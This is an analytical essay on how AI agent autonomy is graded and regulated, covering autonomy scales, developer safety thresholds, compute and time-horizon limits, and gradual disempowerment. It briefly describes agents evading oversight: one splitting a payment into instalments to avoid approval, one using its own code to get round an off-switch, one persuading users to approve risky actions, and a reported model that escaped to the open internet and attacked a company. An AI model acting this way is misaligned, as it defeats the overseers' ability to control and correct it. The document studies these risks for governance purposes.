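Governments could base their definition of autonomous weapons on one function, choosing what to attack, but AI agents have no single function like that. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out with tools, such as a web browser, a database or a link to a bank. One agent may answer an email, delete a file and pay a bill, and its user may want to approve the payment but not care about approving the email.

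Researchers have mostly tried to grade whole agents on a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a guide to sorting companies' agents by risk, traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Engineers later settled on six levels for self-driving cars. Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents* that the newer scales for AI agents measure different things: how much of the work the agent does, the agent's role, or the user's role.

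### Three schemes

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much control people cede to them. Their scale is based on the program's code, particularly how much the AI model determines what the program does next.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
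| Router | Which of two or more prepared paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it creates and runs new code | Nothing |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each level after what the user does.

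| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
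| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log, and can do nothing else except switch the agent off |

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI agents on four scales, each running from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale adapts the one for self-driving cars. An agent at A.0 can act only as its principal, the person or group it works for, dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 it automates a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs human input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything in all circumstances, without oversight or control.

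Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can do in an environment and how much that environment matters to people. People can usually reset a simulated environment. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, and in a physical one, it acts on objects directly.

| Where the agent acts | It can only observe | It has a small impact | It has a substantial impact | It has nearly full control |
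|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Through people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Directly on objects | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Goal complexity runs from having no goal (GC.0), through breaking a goal into subgoals (GC.3), to generating new goals without limit (GC.5). Generality runs from no ability in any domain (G.0) to ability across the whole range of human cognitive tasks (G.5).

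These scales don't combine into a single ranking. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy (A.3 versus A.2) but lower on the other three scales. A Waymo self-driving car has more autonomy and efficacy than either, but less generality than ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), in the journal Nature. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), the framework is still conceptual and has no working measurements.

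### A payments agent on all three scales

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, checks it against the order and instructs the bank's software to send the money. It pays known suppliers up to £1,000 without asking, but it asks the finance manager before it makes a larger payment or pays somebody new. It can use only the functions its developers gave it, so it can't write programs.

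Mitchell and colleagues would class this system as a multi-step agent, one level below the top of their scale. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 4, because the manager is an approver. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, its autonomy is about A.3, since it does most of the work but needs the manager for critical decisions. Its goal complexity is about GC.3. Its generality is G.2, because it handles a small group of related tasks.

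Efficacy is harder to judge, because a bank transfer isn't a physical action and doesn't have to go through a person. E.3 seems the closest fit, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave that rating to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which can also act directly through other software.

The scales disagree more when the company changes the agent.

| Version of the agent | Mitchell and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
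|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before large payments and new suppliers | Multi-step agent | Level 4 | A.3, E.3 |
| Never asks, but the manager can switch it off | Multi-step agent | Level 5 | A.4, E.3 |
| Asks as before, but also writes and runs scripts to read unusual invoices | Fully autonomous agent | Level 4 | A.3, E.3 |
| Asks as before, but works on a simulated bank | Multi-step agent | Level 4 | A.3, E.2 |

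The agent that never asks is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, while the agent that writes scripts is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues'. A ban on every agent that creates and runs new code would therefore stop the company from using the script-writing agent, which asks before each large payment, but allow the one that never asks. Neither agent reaches A.5, because a manager can switch it off and so still has some control over it.

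None of the scales clearly measures how much money the agent can spend without approval, which may matter most to the company. If the agent pays 50 invoices a day and the manager raises the limit from £1,000 to £100,000, the most it could spend in a day without approval rises from £50,000 to £5 million, but the agent has the same functions and the manager is still an approver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closest to covering this. They contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that makes trades worth millions, and suggest that the scale of an agent's impact could become a further dimension.

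### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They imagine an agent with a fixed model and tools, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 5, the same agent finds the data, writes code to analyse it and delivers a finished report. A system with little capability can also have high autonomy, such as a program that can only do arithmetic but runs in the background all day without supervision.

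If they are right, better models don't force anyone to accept more autonomous agents. Anderson and Waxman expect autonomy in weapons to arrive one small automated step at a time, but on this scale someone decides on each step up, and a developer can reverse it by restoring an approval. Commercial pressure to remove approvals may remain.

However, an agent may have more autonomy in practice than its developer designed it to have. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve everything, and that an agent with its own aims could gradually persuade users to approve risky actions. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. For example, the payments agent might settle a £4,000 invoice in four instalments of £1,000, and the manager would never hear about it. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users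 misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. If the company replaced its finance manager with a second program that approved large payments, the payments agent would stay at level 4 even though no human approved anything. This makes the level a poor guide to human control, though the broad definition of "user" may be useful to engineers who want agents to work together.

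Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below that level, and would need a new certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a different environment. Testers would measure the level by running the agent alone, then giving it more and more help until it passed. But this test partly measures capability. An agent that often fails would need a lot of help, so it could get a misleadingly low level even if its developers meant it to work alone.

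### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues don't want anyone to build agents at the top of their scale. They define these as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their argument has three stated premises and needs a fourth:

- The more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
- A fully autonomous agent takes all the control, because its freedom to create and run code could let it override human limits.
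- Full autonomy brings many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, while agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.
- Developers should not build a riskier kind of agent when a safer kind would do as well.
- Therefore, developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

To support the premise about growing risk, they collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and listed 14 values that agents may affect. They find that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. For example, an agent with access to a bank account could buy things for its owner, but could also empty the account. For five other values, including efficiency and helpfulness to the user, they find that autonomy can bring both risks and benefits. This is a reasonable survey of possible harms, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

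Risk usually grows with autonomy, but there are exceptions. Feng and colleagues point out that some information is so complex that a user who intervenes will introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided. The setting matters too. A payments agent that never asks for approval in a simulated bank is much less dangerous than one that usually asks but handles real money.

Even if risk rose at every level without exception, that wouldn't by itself justify a ban at the top. Suppose the five levels bring benefits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and harms of 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30. Harm rises by a larger amount at each level, but the top level has a net value of 20, the same as the level below it. If the top level added no benefit over the one below, its net value would fall to 10, and developers should stop one level short. The argument therefore depends on the premise that there is no clear benefit.

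That premise is hard to reconcile with Mitchell and colleagues' own analysis, in which each higher level gives users more kinds of help. They discuss people who favour full autonomy because it might help us understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, or because they expect an artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over an artificial general intelligence too. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that giving up control never brings any benefit.

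The plausibility of the premise and the scope of the ban both depend on how strictly we read their definition. If any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, as their table of levels implies, the top level includes Feng and colleagues' research agent, which analyses data with its own code and plainly benefits its user. If only agents that act beyond predefined constraints count, the premise is much more plausible, because an agent that writes code within firm limits would provide most of the same help, but the ban would cover far fewer systems. Lassiter and Bent say that fully autonomous agents aren't yet in operation, which could be true only on a strict reading.

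Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake only by checking one warning system against another. The incident is a strong reason to have a human check before an irreversible action, but not specifically a reason to avoid agents that write their own code, since the computers only reported a threat and would count as simple processors on Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

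Other researchers reach more conditional conclusions. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may exceed the benefits in most cases, but think careful development may be justified in a closed environment or where human help makes the results worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who cite Mitchell and colleagues, say full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned (it reliably does what people intend). *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. Regulators would then set limits for each field of use and a ceiling that applies to everyone. Such a ceiling could be set by convention, so regulators could forbid the most autonomous agents without claiming that they differ in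 kind.

### What could make the top level different in kind

To show that the most autonomous agents differ in kind, Mitchell and colleagues would need to add the premise that some moral reason or rule applies only at the top level. Three properties could plausibly support this premise.

**The agent writes and runs its own code.** Mitchell and colleagues explain why this might matter. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with strangers, for instance. An agent that creates new code could cause a security breach its developers never foresaw.

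Some agents are borderline cases of being able to run new code, such as those that write spreadsheet formulas or database queries. An agent that strings together hundreds of ordinary tool calls may also achieve the same thing as a short program. More importantly, what code can do depends on the permissions of the machine that runs it, and permissions come in degrees. A script that can only read invoices is far less dangerous than a ready-made function that sends any amount to any account. When an agent can write code, developers can no longer make it safe just by checking its list of functions and have to restrict what its code can reach. That is a good reason for a different rule, but it doesn't make using the agent a new kind of wrong.

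**No human can stop the agent.** A system either has an off-switch or doesn't, but people also need to be able to use it in time. 凤凰网's report describes an agent that controls an electricity grid and misreads a change in voltage. The agent may reroute power wrongly several times before its supervisor understands the first alarm. The report says organisations should check whether supervisors have enough time, information and authority to take over. Even a manager who switches off the payments agent in time to prevent further payments may not recover money it has already sent.

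The ability to stop an agent therefore comes in degrees, but losing it altogether would change which rules could apply. A company can try out an agent it can stop, watch what happens and withdraw permission if things go badly. If nobody can stop the agent, a trial period or revocable licence would make little sense, so whoever starts it has to be able to justify everything it might ever do.

This is the strongest of the three candidates. It also explains why people worry about agents that write code, since an agent might use its own code to get around an off-switch. But it supports a narrower ban than one on every agent that writes code, and it doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues' level 5 as long as the switch works.

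**The agent sets its own goals.** *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines the highest of its three levels as a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human overseeing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure goals and oversight on separate scales, so an agent might invent new goals and still need approval for every action.

Setting goals also comes in degrees. If the company's agent is told to pay suppliers on time, it may adopt the subgoal of finding a missing invoice. If told to keep suppliers happy and also preserve cash, it has to decide how much each aim matters. If told to look after the company's finances, it might decide to take out a loan. There is no exact point at which interpreting an instruction becomes choosing a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's GC.5 includes both generating goals without limit and interpreting vague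 instructions, although even a modest assistant does some interpreting.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers whether people should let agents change their own objectives. Such an agent might be better at choosing between options that are hard to compare, but it might also pursue aims that conflict with ours, and people would find it harder to track its objectives. The paper also raises the possibility that humans should keep the right to make some trade-offs between values even if machines could make them. Because this objection doesn't depend on risk, it could support the claim that autonomy introduces a new wrong. But it may apply well below the top level of autonomy. When cash is short, a payments agent that pays a struggling small supplier before a large one is already making such a trade-off.

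These properties can also occur separately. An agent that nobody can stop may have a fixed goal and be unable to write code, and an agent that writes code may stop whenever its user tells it to. Someone could argue that only the combination is wrong, as with the armed drone that lacks every human safeguard, but they would then need a scale that measures all three properties.

### Permissions for single actions

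In January 2026 Singapore's government published a framework for companies that use AI agents. MDDI's official announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, the framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide at which checkpoints a human must approve its actions. Computer Weekly reports that the agency behind the framework also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. For example, a finance manager who has approved 500 correct payments may barely look at the next one.

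The United States is at an earlier stage. Its standards agency, NIST, announced an initiative on agents on 17 February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). The National Law Review expects this to lead to voluntary guidelines. Some industry groups are still drawn to a single scale of autonomy. A contributor to the Cloud Security Alliance has sketched one modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, but is unsure whether it is worth developing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

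Cars are a doubtful model for AI agents, because a car has one main task and an office agent has many. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends that security teams grant autonomy for one kind of action at a time. For each workflow, a team records how much autonomy the agent has, who is responsible for it and when the permission expires. A company could do the same with its payments agent. The agent might match invoices to orders without supervision, pay known suppliers up to a limit, and need approval to add a new supplier. It might be barred from changing a supplier's bank details, because a fraudster who tricked it into doing so would receive that supplier's later payments.

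An agent with these permissions is at several levels of autonomy at once, so there is little point in asking for its overall level. The company can still justify each restriction, and the reason for protecting bank details doesn't weaken because the agent has become slightly better at reading invoices. The £1,000 limit is more vulnerable to gradual change, because a manager could always raise it by another £100. An expiry date helps by forcing someone to reconsider the limit, provided they compare the new limit with the original one and not just with last year's.

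## Thresholds that trigger duties for AI developers

Payments vary continuously in size, but the manager's £1,000 limit creates a duty that either applies or doesn't. The companies that build the most capable AI models have set similar limits for themselves. An *autonomy threshold* is a stated level of an agent's autonomy or capability at which a rule or safeguard begins to apply. Whoever sets one must choose what to measure, which level triggers a duty, what that duty is, and who judges whether a model has reached that level.

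A developer's duty starts all at once when its models reach a threshold, even though the danger may rise gradually. One reason is that companies can't usefully add safeguards in tiny steps, such as a tenth of a security system each time their models improve a little. Outsiders also need a clear threshold to check whether a company kept its promises. The exact threshold can be set by convention, like the 14-day limit on embryo research.

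### What three companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the ones most relevant here concern AI research. A model that did much of the work of building its successors might speed up progress so much that the other dangers arrived before anyone was ready.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross this threshold. The first is if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the rate it would see without AI's help, plausibly because AI is doing the research. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double that rate contains two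 normal years of progress, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress for several months so that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

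Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. In the September 2025 version, one level for AI research applied once AI had substantially sped up progress in the field compared with the past, and another applied once AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels in certain domains. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a model at a critical level needs a *safety case* before general release, which is an argument that severe risks are acceptably low.

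| Company | What it measures | What crossing requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether models could replace its researchers, or have doubled the pace of progress | Security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |
| OpenAI | How much models help its researchers, or how fast new generations arrive | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | The company's leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
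| Google DeepMind | Whether AI has sped up progress, or could do a research team's work | An approved safety case before general release, and tighter security | A governance body within the company |

All three companies make the final decision themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, and that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly finds little external accountability. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

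These thresholds measure what a model can do, or how it has affected the pace of research, rather than how much people let it do alone. Anthropic once had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help. In October 2024 it reduced this to a checkpoint for further testing, having decided that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't require stricter safeguards. Another of its current thresholds comes closer to measuring autonomy, since it applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for independent action and deception. A company could reach this threshold just by giving an existing model more access.

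### The European compute figure

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations as a stand-in for risk, not as the exact point where a model becomes dangerous. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is safe, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model or change the threshold. California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶, which is ten times as high. Both thresholds can be reasonable, just as limits of 28 and 30 days on embryo research can both be reasonable.

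Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against records of chips and running time. A developer also can't avoid the threshold by having its model perform badly on a test. But compute becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for the same result fell to a third each year, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations one year later using about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold. Someone therefore has to keep revising the threshold, and each revision renews the disagreement about where to set it.

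### A line at 108 hours

METR grades models by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

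Suppose a government required outside approval for any model with a horizon above 108 hours. That threshold is two doublings from 27 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in about seven months. For a threshold of T hours, the wait is 3.6 × log₂(T/27) months.

| Line | Doublings away | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 1 | 3.6 |
| 108 hours | 2 | 7.2 |
| 216 hours | 3 | 10.8 |
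| 432 hours | 4 | 14.4 |

Doubling the threshold delays the duty by only 3.6 months. This also weakens the complaint that the threshold is arbitrary, because lowering it from 108 hours to 100 would bring the duty forward by only about 12 days. Leaving enough time to prepare matters more. If models become dangerous at 108 hours and the safeguards take six months to build, work has to start when the horizon is about 34 hours, which is less than six weeks away at the current pace.

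The forecast depends on the trend continuing. On METR's original tasks, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that pace the line would be 14 months away. Measurement is also difficult. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the crossing by about four months.

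Estimates for a single model can be much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the present rate. One cause is a shortage of long tasks that people have completed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At 108 hours per task, it would take 10,800 hours, so checking the threshold gets more expensive as models approach it.

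A time horizon describes the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time, rather than how long anyone lets it work alone. A model may finish a 27-hour task in minutes, and its developer can still make it ask before every command. A thermostat runs for years without supervision and would fail nearly every task METR sets. The 50% success rate also makes the horizon a poor guide to how much work a company should delegate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 108-hour threshold would therefore determine which models need approval, but separate rules would be needed for what those models may do.

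### Whether progress shows a break

A sudden jump in progress would be a natural place for a threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

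This doubling can happen without a jump in ability. When ability grows steadily, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. A company that looked only at this rate might mistake steady growth for a sudden change.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

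According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the change. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the internal models show a continuing acceleration.

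Other measures give mixed evidence on how general this is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text show a break in the trend, but two broader indices of capability don't. METR suspects this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

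Whether the pace has changed also depends on the scale. If a horizon grows from 10 hours to 20 and then to 40 in equal periods, the second gain is twice the first in hours but the same in doublings. Doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without measuring how much better one is than another. A ranking is enough for a limit on time horizons, which only requires knowing whether a model is above the limit. Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of progress, so it also needs a scale with meaningful distances.

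### When Anthropic crossed its threshold

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI research. It is hard to say when this happened. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described their effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. On 5 November, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already met the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

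According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The filing a day later relied on what the company expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

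Anthropic crossed its threshold but couldn't name a model that had crossed it. We should expect this with a gradual series, and the duties still began. But nearly four months passed between METR's earliest plausible date and the filing, which is longer than one doubling of the time horizon.

Anthropic had also revised the definition on 8 July. Under the new wording, steady progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company explained that it wants to identify the point at which acceleration becomes self-reinforcing, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders have less reason to trust a threshold that a company can redefine as it gets close.

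### Whether the lines hold

A developer can weaken the duty attached to a threshold without moving the threshold. Under its earlier policies, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It kept to this in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections against biological weapons without being sure that its model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 it removed the unconditional commitment. It now separates plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

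Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risks are contained. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't match their safeguards. Anthropic may pause at other times but hasn't promised to. Its plans for the research threshold consist mainly of security projects, monitoring, tests and reports, so crossing that threshold in November didn't by itself require a pause.

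Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. A single company also can't achieve some safeguards alone, and a RAND report described the highest standard of security for models as "currently not possible". Governments had shown little interest in safety rules. The thresholds were also ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended.

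The point about competitors is serious, because a limit among rivals lasts only if each expects the others to keep it. Ambiguity is a weaker reason, because Anthropic handled an ambiguous case in 2025 by applying the safeguards anyway, and it could have kept that policy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In November, The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited the dropped commitment to pause.

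OpenAI's experience with thresholds is also mixed. In July 2026, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) disagreed about whether a model had crossed the Critical line for cyberattacks. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said it had exploited an unknown flaw, got onto the open internet and attacked another company, and he asked what would count as Critical if this didn't. The line could also be read as requiring a more severe kind of flaw. OpenAI had rated its newest model at the time High. It was later more cautious about a newer model, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

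In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, 2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety. But the standard concerned how the model behaved, not how autonomous or capable it was, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can more easily keep a standard that a better-behaved model can meet within weeks than one that might require it to stop advancing while its rivals continue.

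### Gradual disempowerment as an empirical slope

Even if every developer kept to its thresholds, people might lose control through many changes that no threshold covers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any machine seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them.

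Each decision to replace people with software may be sensible by itself. A firm that keeps human accountants may lose business to one that doesn't, and a ministry may get better advice from software than from its staff. Changes in one area also make it harder to resist changes in another, because firms that no longer depend on workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

As an empirical slippery slope argument, this has a clear feared outcome, in which people can no longer correct the institutions that govern them. It doesn't fit van der Burg's definition of a slippery slope, because many different actors take the steps. It is more like Parfit's Harmless Torturers, whose individual contributions nobody notices. Refusing one replacement therefore does almost nothing to prevent the outcome, so it is more useful to ask whether a shared rule would prevent it.

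Some evidence supports the mechanisms. Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional commitment illustrates how competition makes restraint harder. In its November filing, the company also warns that, as AI does more of its work, it "may lose visibility" into processes that people may then struggle to understand and control. For governments, the closest comparison is states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Many are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the danger depends heavily on which institutions exist before people lose their bargaining power.

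Critics can reply that people would still own the machines and could vote to tax their profits. This would help as long as votes controlled governments, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that this control would weaken too. People could plausibly also use AI to notice what was happening and organise against it. But an AI that faithfully serves one company will help that company compete, which may make things worse for everyone else, so making each system obey its user isn't enough to solve problems caused by competition between users.

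The evidence for the whole slide is much weaker than the evidence for its parts. Google DeepMind's figure of 88% shows that people still take part in most code changes at one of the companies where replacing them should be easiest, but not how much they understand or how often they overrule the machine. Better evidence of a slide would be a fall in both the share of decisions that people can explain and reverse and governments' dependence on taxing their citizens' work. If both stayed steady while AI did more of the work, that would count against the prediction.

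The benefits of using AI in ordinary work are too large to give up because of such an uncertain prediction. As a less drastic precaution, institutions could keep enough trained staff to take a task back from AI, and test from time to time whether those staff can still do it.
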